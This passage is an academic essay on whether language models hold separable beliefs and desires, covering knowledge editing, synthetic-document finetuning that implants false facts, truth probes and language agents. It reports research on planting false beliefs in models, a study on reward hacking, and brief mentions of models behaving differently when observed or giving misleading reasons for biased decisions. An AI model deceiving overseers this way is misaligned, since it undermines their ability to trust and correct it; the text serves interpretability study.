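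Egan also points out that people rarely lose exactly one belief. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. A separate belief therefore has to be a state that can be gained or lost along with its immediate consequences while most other states remain unchanged. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel described a simple network in which a representation spread over many units could do this.

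Ramsey and colleagues had already conceded that a system can store items separately even if nobody can see where each one is. A computer may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence without erasing any other. If networks turned out to have a hidden arrangement like this, they said, their argument would be "seriously undermined". But they thought their critics had to show that such an arrangement was likely.

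### Changing one fact in a language model

Language models are much larger networks, with billions of weights, that learn to predict text. *Knowledge editing* is the practice of altering a model's weights so that it gives a different answer about one fact, without training it again from the start. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a well-known method called ROME in 2022. It treats a grid of weights inside the model, W, as something like a lookup table. When the model reads "France", a pattern of activity x enters the grid, and the pattern that comes out helps to produce "Paris". To make the model say that the capital of France is Rome, the method adds a correction:

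W′ = W + b aᵀ

Here a and b are lists of numbers, and the correction multiplies every number in b by every number in a. The grid's output for any pattern x then changes by

(a · x) b,

where a · x measures how strongly x points in the direction of a. The editor chooses a so that a · x is large for "France" and close to zero for other subjects, and chooses b so that the new output leads to "Rome".

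The correction can alter every weight in the grid, so no single weight stores the new fact, just as no single weight in Network A stores the fact about dogs. But if a · x is zero for everything except France, the correction affects nothing else. A change spread over all the weights can therefore still have separate effects, so step 3 of the 1990 argument doesn't follow from premise 2.

In practice, patterns for different subjects overlap, so a · x is rarely zero and edits have side effects. A good edit should also change some related facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an athlete who changes teams. Facts that depend on the team should change too, while the athlete's nationality should stay the same.

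Edited models don't reliably draw such consequences. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 edits on models that fill in missing words in any order. On questions about what logically follows from an edit, LLaDA scored 33% and Dream scored 50%. These scores are weak evidence because they cover only nine facts for LLaDA and eight for Dream. Facts were included only if two versions of the editing method had both changed them and suitable questions were available.

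The unwanted effects of edits are partly predictable. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, measured how much 11,427 facts overlapped in the activity of a single middle layer. Their measure correlated with the side effects of edits 62.2% more strongly, on average, than earlier methods did. If facts interfere more when their patterns overlap more, then facts in these networks are separable to varying degrees.

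### A model that bakes cakes at 450°F

Changing a model's answer to one question is different from changing what it takes to be true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to measure the difference using 24 false facts. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three ways of getting a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, to accept each of them:

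- a *prompt*, the most convincing of 20 that another model had written;
- *AlphaEdit*, a recent method of editing weights in the same general way as ROME;
- *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training the model further on text that takes the false fact for granted, here 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and the like, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

To test how far a false fact spread, researchers gave the models tasks that didn't mention it: writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they get. Models given the fact in a prompt or trained on documents containing it generally used it in these tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't. An edit often led a model to adopt one consequence of the fact without the others.

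That comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit because it works best on short facts, like the capital of France. Slocum and colleagues had to split each story into single sentences, and longer phrases made the edits less precise. Still, giving AlphaEdit many more versions of each sentence did not consistently improve the results.

They also told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and separately had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. The models given the false fact in a prompt often abandoned it. The models trained on documents mostly kept affirming it, except when it was absurd, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Making a trained model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments), didn't consistently make it less likely to affirm the false facts either. These results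 help address Norby's worry about the friend who goes along with talk of a gold tooth. A model told to pretend that a false fact was true also did well on direct questions, but did badly when told to scrutinise its reasoning.

Implanting a fact in a model sometimes produced something like Lewis's fragmented beliefs. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

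The effects have limits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. Models that learn to hack rewards can start misbehaving in unrelated ways. The documents did not protect the model from this, although a model that thought hacking was harmless might have been less prone to it.

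### What else changes

If Henry could learn where his keys were only by getting worse at telling fact from fiction, we would hesitate to say that he had just gained one belief. Something a little like this can happen to a model trained on false documents. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, made 25 versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They then asked whether various things were real or fictional, and calculated

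separation = average P("real") for 24 real things − average P("real") for 24 invented ones,

where P("real") is the probability that the model answers "real". A perfect score is 1. By this measure, training on a false fact made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". Yet their scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic hardly moved, which suggests that such tests can miss important side effects.

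Sutradhar and Roger also found evidence of separate beliefs. They used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. In a model trained on one false fact, these words were still common when it processed other false facts, but not when it processed the one it was trained on.

They mainly wanted to avoid retraining a model for each new fact. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a labelled slot before each document. They then filled the slot with facts that were not in the training data. They counted a response as a success if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. The success rate on simple questions was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When repeatedly challenged,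 this model abandoned the fact more easily than models trained on that particular fact.

This partly answers an old complaint about Network A, that we can tell Henry where his keys are, whereas a network would need extensive retraining. This model needs only one sentence in the slot. But the fact is easy to separate from the others only because the sentence is, and if we delete the sentence, the weights don't retain the fact. The model is more like Ana reading Ben's note on the fridge door than Ana remembering on Tuesday what she saw on Monday.

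### Separate beliefs or separate outputs?

If an edited model says that the capital of France is Rome but still plans a trip to the French parliament in Paris, the edit has changed only an output, like altering one line in Block's list of conversations. Most of the changes AlphaEdit made in the study by Slocum and colleagues seem to be of this kind.

The models trained on documents did more than this, since their recipes, code and budgets all changed to fit the new temperature. When Ben's phone call changed everything Ana did about beer, a single state was the natural explanation because she had heard only one sentence. The model was trained on 40,000 documents, so it might have picked up many separate habits, one for recipes, one for ovens and one for budgets.

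Slocum and colleagues also varied the diversity of the documents while keeping their number fixed. Models that had read only paraphrases of one text answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents, but used the fact much less elsewhere. This could mean that variety helps a model connect one state to the rest of what it knows, or that it trains more of the separate habits. Another result favours a common state. When they limited training to one correction of the form b aᵀ for each grid of weights they adjusted, the false facts still took hold if the model went through the documents ten times. Many unrelated habits would be hard to fit into such a restricted change, though not impossible, because a model has many such grids.

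These researchers also inserted more than a single proposition. They wrote a description several paragraphs long for each fact, because a bare claim leaves too much open. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't settle whether a year is still the same length. So what someone can add to a model separately looks more like a new region on a map than one sentence in a belief box. Egan's version of separability allows for this, but the view that each belief has its own stored sentence does not.

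The experiments also don't show that the model's *original* beliefs were separate. It may be possible to add and remove one belief separately even if the model doesn't store its original beliefs that way. And even after inserting a fact, we still have to ask whether the model believes anything. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, testing whether a model believes an inserted fact takes much the same tests as we would use for any other belief.

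Even so, these models weaken the 1990 argument, which depended on the claim that overlapping storage rules out separable states. They store information in overlapping weights, yet someone can add one connected body of information that guides many tasks and leaves most others roughly as they were. The argument has this problem whether or not we call the information a belief, and whether or not human memory works the same way. To show that a single state produces the cake model's behaviour, researchers would have to find a pattern of activity whose suppression returns the recipes, the oven code and the maintenance budget to 350°F without changing the model's answers about bread.

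## How belief is tested for in language models

To find a single state behind the cake model's recipes, oven code and budgets, researchers would first need a way to read what a network represents. They usually use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the network's internal activity.

### What a probe reads

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* with the prompt "New Orleans is in".

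1. The model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of (usually thousands of) numbers.
2. The embeddings pass through a long series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the embedding for "in" picks up information from "New" and "Orleans".
3. Each layer also runs every embedding through a small neural network, which changes it further.
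4. From the last token's embedding in the last layer, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one.
5. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text, and then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Neither kind of training aims to give the model beliefs, and some critics conclude that something that only predicts words can't know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people still track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track which sentences are true because this helps it predict the next word.

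The standard way to look for such tracking is set out in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short post by the same two philosophers. Researchers give the model many true and false sentences and record one embedding for each. They normally use the last token's embedding from a late layer, since information flows forward and only the last token can reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives these embeddings with the labels "true" and "false", but never the sentences themselves. A *linear* probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds everything up and turns the total into a probability:

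P(true) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights and b until the probabilities match the labels. The trained weights define a direction in the space of possible embeddings, and the further an embedding lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the sentence being true.

### A probe that fails on "not"

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The first, x₁, is high when the main words of a sentence often occur together in ordinary text, and the second, x₂, is high when the sentence is true. Suppose also that a probe trained only on sentences without negation, like the first two in this table, ends up with weights w₁ = w₂ = 5 and bias b = −5.

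| Sentence | x₁ (words go together) | x₂ (true) | Probe's P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Penguins can fly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Penguins cannot fly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

In the training sentences, x₁ and x₂ always agree, so both fit the labels equally well, and training has split the weight between them. On negated sentences they disagree and cancel out, so the probe does no better than chance. If training had put all the weight on x₁, the probe would have done just as well on the first two sentences but got both of the others wrong.

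Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on their own sentences, which contained no negations. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) tested these probes and another kind, and found that neither generalised well. Herrmann and Levinstein report that adding negations to a set of common facts reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

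Later research is more encouraging. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues found two relevant directions in models' activity. One follows truth in general, while the other also depends on whether the sentence is negated. A probe trained without negations cannot distinguish them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that how well such a probe generalises may depend more on the model than on the probe.

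Negations are easy to add to the training sentences, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is well settled, and these also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that even truth probes that generalize well to new data may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and that plausible falsehoods may affect them differently from obvious ones.

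### Information that a model doesn't use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an accurate probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model's decisions depend on it. Similarly, you can tell the time from a street lamp's shadow, but the shadow doesn't control when the lamp switches on. Stich raised the same problem with his imaginary screen, and the solution is the same, which is to change the state and see what happens.

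*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes cases in which researchers removed information that a probe could read very accurately, and the model's performance didn't necessarily drop much. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how this can happen by breaking a model's activity into many features and comparing those that only the probe relies on with those that the model relies on too. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. Removing probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behavior.

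A state can also affect a model's output without being easy to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, altering the parts of the network that process the objects strongly affected the answer, although probes could read the count from those parts only poorly. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the same parts accurately, but altering them had little effect. Someone who looked for beliefs in the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore end up studying a state that has little effect on the model's answers.

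Interventions can also give misleading results. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) points out that an intervention may leave some of the targeted information in place, so that a state seems to have no effect when it does. An intervention may also change other properties correlated with the target, so that their effects are wrongly attributed to the target.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

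Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria because no single test is enough. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy**: on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, what we read from the representation should mostly be true. If the model has degrees of confidence, they should be high for truths and low for falsehoods.
- **Coherence**: the readings should fit together. If we read that Paris is in France, we shouldn't also read that it isn't, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
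- **Uniformity**: the same way of reading the representation should work for cities, numbers, plants and everything else.
- **Use**: the model should use the representation as one would use a belief in working out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because they want beliefs to help explain why models are so successful, and false ones rarely would. They compare this requirement to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where we start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining. Once a method for identifying a model's beliefs works on easy questions, it could reveal false beliefs about harder ones.

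Coherence alone is too weak a test of belief. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find beliefs without labeling sentences as true or false, by searching a model's activations for a direction along which a sentence and its negation have opposite values. But if most Westerners believe a sentence, they mostly disbelieve its negation, so the search could just as well find a representation of what Westerners think instead of what the model believes.

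To illustrate use, the two philosophers imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple when leaving the house in the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the truth direction towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers at least some protection, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. This would be a much better test than asking whether umbrellas keep people dry and getting the answer "false", because the shift might change that one answer by affecting only what the model says.

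The criteria closely match the explicit-representation proposal. Use is the role condition, accuracy is some of the evidence for the content condition, and coherence and uniformity bear on integration. But uniformity is a stronger requirement than a representationalist needs. Ana might store her beliefs about the kitchen as a map and her beliefs about grammar as sentences, and both would be beliefs if her reasoning could draw on them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity is partly a practical requirement, since we couldn't do much with representations if we had to look for each one in a different way.

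The proposal concerns a state r that means that there is beer in the fridge, but a truth direction has no such content, because it is the same for sentences about beer, Paris and penguins. It is more like the label on Fodor's belief box. The position of an embedding along that direction might show whether the model takes the sentence it is processing to be true, but what the sentence means must depend on other features of the embedding. A probe also measures activity that lasts only while the model processes the text, so even meeting all four criteria would mainly be evidence about occurrent judgements. To learn how a model stores its standing beliefs, we would need evidence about its weights, such as the results of knowledge editing.

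### Mendozza and Søgaard's results

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to ordinary next-token models. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the *residual stream* and on the outputs of individual *attention heads*. The residual stream is the embedding that each layer adds to as it passes through the network. Attention heads move information between tokens.

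- Large models did well on accuracy, since their activity differed strongly between true and false sentences.
- They met the use criterion, because pushing activity along the directions that the probes had found reliably changed what the models went on to do.
- On coherence, which the two researchers measured partly by testing probes on data sets other than those they were trained on, the results were only moderate.
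- They found uniform truth directions across subjects when they trained the probes on varied data.

The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal functionalism.

This is better evidence than an accurate probe alone would be, because it includes an intervention. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had already done something similar. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Marks and Tegmark altered the activity their probes had linked to truth and checked whether a model got worse at telling true statements from false ones. The result gives only limited support for uniformity, because a probe trained on cities and plants together might do well by combining features that the model keeps separate. It would be stronger evidence if a probe trained only on sentences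 about cities also worked for plants, since that would be hard to explain without a shared representation.

The moderate coherence fits the findings of *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which used probes to estimate models' degrees of confidence and found little exact coherence among them. The paper treats the probes' numbers as estimates of how strongly a model's representations support a claim, not as direct observations of what the model believes. People's beliefs are also far from perfectly coherent, so moderate coherence isn't a reason to deny that models have beliefs. But it does make it harder to say which proposition a model believes when two wordings of a claim get different readings.

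### From active concepts to attitudes

Suppose a scan of Ana's brain showed that her concepts of beer and the fridge were active. The scan wouldn't show whether she believed there was beer in the fridge, wanted there to be, or was telling Ben there wasn't any. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that much research on what goes on inside AI systems has the same limitation.

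One of his examples is the *sparse auto-encoder*, a second network that redescribes a model's activity using many units, only a few of which are active at once. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest version had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified the corresponding activity, the model kept talking about the bridge. This is good evidence that the model has a concept of the bridge, or something like one. But if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system could be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Even when we know which proposition a system represents, we also need to know its attitude to that proposition, because a system that believes that banks often deny loans to some group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

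Chalmers uses the name *propositional interpretability* for explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. The ideal would be *thought logging*, in which a second system records the first one's attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program goes roughly like this:

- Goal: win this game.
- Judgement (80% confident): moving the queen to f8 will win it.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.
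- Action: move the queen to f8.

The log looks much like the steps in Fodor's account of how Ana got off the sofa, with a label for each box. It could also include the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. A complete log would never end, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active or especially important attitudes.

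Researchers have used some probes to read whole propositions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read which pieces were on which squares. When researchers replaced the activity for a black piece on square e4 with the activity for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there. Jiahai Feng and colleagues used separate probes for names and countries, plus one that detects which name goes with which country, to read the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. If this works more generally, it will be evidence that models build propositions out of reusable parts, as Fodor expected of thought.

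But these methods reveal little about attitudes. Researchers train probes for belief on sentences they know to be true or false, and Chalmers points out that they have no comparable labels for goals. A model asked to write down its reasoning produces what looks like a log, but this text may omit or misstate what led to its answer.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, 2026) offers some evidence that content and attitude can be separate inside a model. The experiments used text in which what someone believes differs from what is true, as in Sally's story. The models seem to hold the value, such as a colour, in the same format whether it belongs to the belief or to reality, and a different mechanism selects which of the two to report. When Steele transferred activity from one case to the other in three models, the reading moved between 87% and 95% of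 the way. So someone who could read only the value would not know whether it was part of a character's mistake. These are beliefs that a model ascribes to others, and we don't yet know whether models treat their own goals and judgements in a similar way.

Thought logging doesn't presuppose representationalism. Chalmers says that a system could have propositional attitudes without a language of thought, and he includes *generalised* attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, has one that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and another whose goal is 70. People who disagree about whether AI systems have minds can therefore still pursue the project, but a log entry wouldn't establish that the system believes anything in the proposal's sense, which requires integration.

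### One number behind sixteen answers

An interpretivist doesn't need to look inside the model at all. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it helps to predict models' answers if we assume that they hold beliefs. They used 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a certain player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out who is who;
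- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher average result.

For every case, they asked the model 16 separate questions. Three were about how likely the answer was to be yes, and one of these asked for a number. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets of three. For example, a model might have to act if the probability is above one third, or to act given that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or to take a bet that wins two points if the answer is yes and loses one if it is no. If z is the probability of yes, the bet is worth taking when

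2z − (1 − z) > 0,

that is, when z is above 1/3. So a model that held a degree of belief and followed instructions would make the same choice all three times.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision j, they fitted the equation

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z). The restriction on βⱼ means that a higher z can only make yes more likely. Without some such restriction, one number could encode any behaviour whatever. The size of βⱼ shows how closely the decision depends on z. Suppose that a model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 1/3. If βⱼ is 4, it will say yes 94% of the time when z is 0.5 and 6% of the time when z is 0.2. If βⱼ is 0.5, the figures are 59% and 41%, and z hardly helps.

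The equations were tested on new cases by estimating each case's hidden number, z, from some of the answers and using it to predict the rest. The test covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The fit was much worse for less capable models. A version with two hidden numbers per case predicted no better.

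When the researchers fitted their equations to two of the three areas, or to two of the three ways of presenting a decision, they could also accurately predict the best models' answers in the third, but not the weaker models' answers. Weaker models tended to answer equivalent questions differently, and often needed to be more certain before acting when a decision was presented as a bet.

For the best models, the answer to the single question that asked for a number had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This suggests that these models' stated probabilities are a good guide to their choices. Their reports of their reasons may be less reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options that differed in several graded attributes. They could predict a model's new choices well from its earlier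 ones, but the model had only limited ability to identify which attribute had mattered.

Smolin and Wilder say their test concerns only whether attributing beliefs *predicts* a model's answers, and that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. They also tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions.

These results fit Dennett's view, since one number per case is a much shorter description than 16 answers and so captures a real pattern. But they don't show that a single state produces the answers. All 16 questions about a patient come with the same medical facts. If a model had 16 separate mechanisms, each good at estimating the patient's risk from those facts, their answers would also agree closely. The better the mechanisms were, the more closely their answers would agree. Block's machine could also pass the test if its programmers had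 chosen its answers consistently.

Another experiment does point to a common cause. Smolin and Wilder let two of the models reason in writing about each case before answering, and sampled several different pieces of reasoning per case. About half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning it had written. Answers that followed the same reasoning also usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning did. The medical facts were the same each time, so they can't explain this. But the common cause is, at least partly, a text the model can read, like Ben's note on the fridge door. The result also suggests that the model often hadn't settled on a probability beforehand and worked one out when asked, as Ana does when she subtracts the bottles she has drunk.

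### Should we start with behaviour?

Friedman and Duede think that researchers looking for attitudes in models should not start by looking inside them. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and merely *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting, as Norby's friend did with the gold tooth. An accepted claim can be true, guide what a model writes, come up in many subjects and fit with the other things the model accepts, so a representation could meet all four criteria without being a belief. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same in different contexts, while what we accept varies with what is at stake.

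They support this with two examples from an article on neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues. The first is that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather, but someone who has watched birds flap their wings can ask what feathers contribute. The second concerns fish that use electric fields to find their way in the dark. Researchers had mapped how these fish respond to signals that cover their whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals come mostly from other fish, while prey produces signals that affect just a small area. When they imitated the smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

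Friedman and Duede recommend studying how language models behave in many kinds of conversation, while varying their training, their prompts, the tools they can use and how much of the earlier conversation they can see. They think work on internal states can provide part of the answer, but not all of it.

Herrmann and Levinstein had defended the opposite order. We can find out how likely Ana thinks it is that there is beer in the fridge by offering her a bet, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. They also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. But researchers can see and change everything inside a model and restart it in exactly the same state. What a model says is also sometimes not enough. If a company uses a model to interview applicants, the model may give good-sounding reasons for its recommendations while actually relying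 on the applicants' race or gender.

The claim that models behave in too few ways is less convincing than it was in 2024. As Friedman and Duede note, models can now search the web, write and run code, and send emails. Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that a model's inability to spend its winnings is less of a problem than it seemed, since the best models chose consistently between imaginary bets.

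Still, the electric fish don't show that behaviour is enough, because the researchers learned from behaviour which signals to use and then found the mechanism by looking inside. A similar method could work for belief and acceptance. Researchers could read a model's internal activity while changing the evidence and the stakes separately, and check whether the state that guides its answers changes with the evidence or with the stakes. Friedman and Duede mention that models may change their behaviour when they detect that someone is observing them. If a model did this consistently, even many varied conversations under observation could mislead researchers about what it would do unobserved, and evidence about its internal states would be especially valuable.

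### A result that would favour representationalism

Interpretivists can accept that a model has an internal state that explains its answers, so finding one would not refute their view. But interpretivism doesn't predict such a state for each belief, and representationalism does, so experimental results can count more strongly for or against representationalism.

The studies by Mendozza and Søgaard and by Smolin and Wilder suggest how to design a test for belief. An experimenter would start with one patient for whom a model's 16 answers all fit a value of z around 0.2. The experimenter would find the activity that carries this estimate and change it to correspond to 0.6, without altering the medical facts in the prompt, then ask all 16 questions again, along with questions about the patient's age and about other patients.

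If all the answers about kidney disease changed as the equations predict for a z of 0.6, and the other answers stayed the same, one state with that content would be guiding many different decisions. This is what the content, role and integration conditions require, at least for an occurrent belief. If researchers could change the answers only one at a time, even after a thorough search, the model would still fit the pattern of a believer. An interpretivist would say that it believed the patient was probably healthy, and a representationalist would have to deny this or give up representationalism.

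There could be even clearer evidence for representationalism if a state inside the model disagreed with the best interpretation of its past behaviour. Suppose that all its answers so far suggested that it thought the patient was healthy, but the internal state that had guided its decisions in other cases indicated disease. If the model then ordered treatment as soon as it had the chance, the state would have been a better guide than the pattern. (Dennett could still reply that the pattern always included what the model would do if it had the chance.)

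No study yet seems to provide either result. Mendozza and Søgaard intervened on a direction for truth in general, so their experiment bears more on what makes a state a belief than on whether each belief has its own state. Smolin and Wilder measured many different effects of one supposed belief but didn't look for it inside the model. Slocum and colleagues changed many related answers but didn't locate a single state responsible for them.

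## Desire in artificial agents, and which system would have it

Researchers have no good way to read a model's goals from its internal activity, because they lack labelled examples to train a probe on. They don't need a probe to find the goals of *language agents*, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, and that keep their memories and goals as English text in files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents have beliefs and desires on nearly every leading theory of what those are.

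### Planning a party in Smallville

Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with language agents in 2023. Each agent starts with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and that goal led to action roughly as follows.

1. As the agent moves around the town, the program records what it observes in a *memory stream*, a growing file of English sentences.
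2. The file soon becomes too long to use all at once, so the program has the language model score the memories for importance and pick out those relevant to the agent's situation.
3. The program also asks the model for more general conclusions, for example about the agent's values and relationships, and stores them.
4. It gives the model the party goal and a summary of important events, and the model writes a plan for the day. The plan goes into the file too.
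5. Following the plan, the agent meets a neighbour, invites them to the party and asks what they would like to do there.
6. The neighbour's answer becomes a new memory, and the model takes it into account when it next revises the plan.

The agent ended up inviting every resident of the town. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, but the argument depends mainly on how the program uses the text.

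### Does the text meet the three conditions?

If desires are explicit representations, an agent wants a party only if it contains a state that represents a party, that state plays the role of a desire, and the agent as a whole can use it.

The role condition is fairly easy to test, because anyone with access to the file could do what Stich imagined doing to the tiny screen in his head. If they deleted the goal before the agent had made any plans, it would have no reason to invite anyone. If they changed "Valentine's Day party" to "chess tournament", it would presumably invite people to that. (Deleting the goal later might make no difference, since the stored plans would still mention the party.)

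It is less obvious what makes the party goal a desire and not a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the agent believes that P if its memory stream contains a sentence meaning that P, and desires that P if the stream contains "You desire that P". Beliefs and desires would then share one box, and the word "desire" would mark which sentences are desires. This seems to support Pearce's view that belief and desire differ in content, and Mendelovici's view that we have attitudes because we ascribe them to ourselves. But if a neighbour told the agent, "You desire to be famous", and the agent recorded the remark without ever making plans to become famous, we wouldn't say that it wanted fame. The party goal is a better candidate for a desire because of its role in the program's planning.

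The content condition is harder. The sentences in the file have meanings in English, but so does Ben's note on the fridge door, and the fridge doesn't believe anything. If the programmers had stored everything in a private code that the model had learned to read, the agent would have behaved the same way. Whether the agent meets the condition therefore depends on how the model handles the sentences, and on whether its internal states represent a party when it reads about one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini joke that the agent's language of thought is English, but the file can't give the agent thoughts unless something in the agent understands it.

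The file is well integrated, since the agent's plans, conversations and general conclusions all draw on it, and one remark from a neighbour can affect them all. The model retrieves only some of the memories at a time and may miss one it needs, but people do this too, like Jack with his neighbour in 23-H. The agent also relies on a great deal that isn't in the file, such as what a party is and that guests won't come unless they hear about it. It would be odd to say that the agent believes its neighbour likes dancing but has no belief about what dancing is. So even here, where we can read the text, the stored sentences are only part of what the agent would have to believe.

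### The verdicts, theory by theory

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories and ask what each implies about language agents.

| Theory | What it requires | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism without feelings | Dispositions to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | Yes, and perhaps some much simpler systems do too |
| Interpretivism | Behaviour that makes sense as that of a rational agent with the attitude | Yes |
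| Dispositionalism with feelings | The right experiences as well | Only as in-between cases, if they aren't conscious |
| Hedonic theory of desire | A disposition to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be so | No, if they aren't conscious |
| Representationalism | An internal representation with the right content and causal powers | Yes |
| Functionalism based on common sense | States that do what everyday psychology takes beliefs and desires to do | Yes, because programmers designed them to |
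| Psychofunctionalism | States that work as the science of the human mind finds ours do | Perhaps not |

The "yes" from interpretivism seems secure, because without the goal of a party it would be hard to explain why the agent had so many conversations in one day. The "yes" from representationalism depends on the answer about content. The answer from psychofunctionalism is doubtful, partly because nothing in the memory stream makes evidence against a belief feel unpleasant. This doubt matters more than a single row in the table suggests, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who defend representationalism at length, are psychofunctionalists. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention the standard complaint that psychofunctionalism is chauvinistic, since it could deny beliefs to intelligent aliens just because their minds work differently from ours.

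Only two of these theories make consciousness necessary for a clear case of desire, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find neither well motivated. Someone could want to do her duty and take no pleasure in doing it. If aliens arrived, we could find out what they believed and wanted while still being unsure whether they felt anything. An agent could also be conscious and want very little. So evidence that an agent has desires doesn't show that it has experiences, and most theories allow an agent without experiences to have desires.

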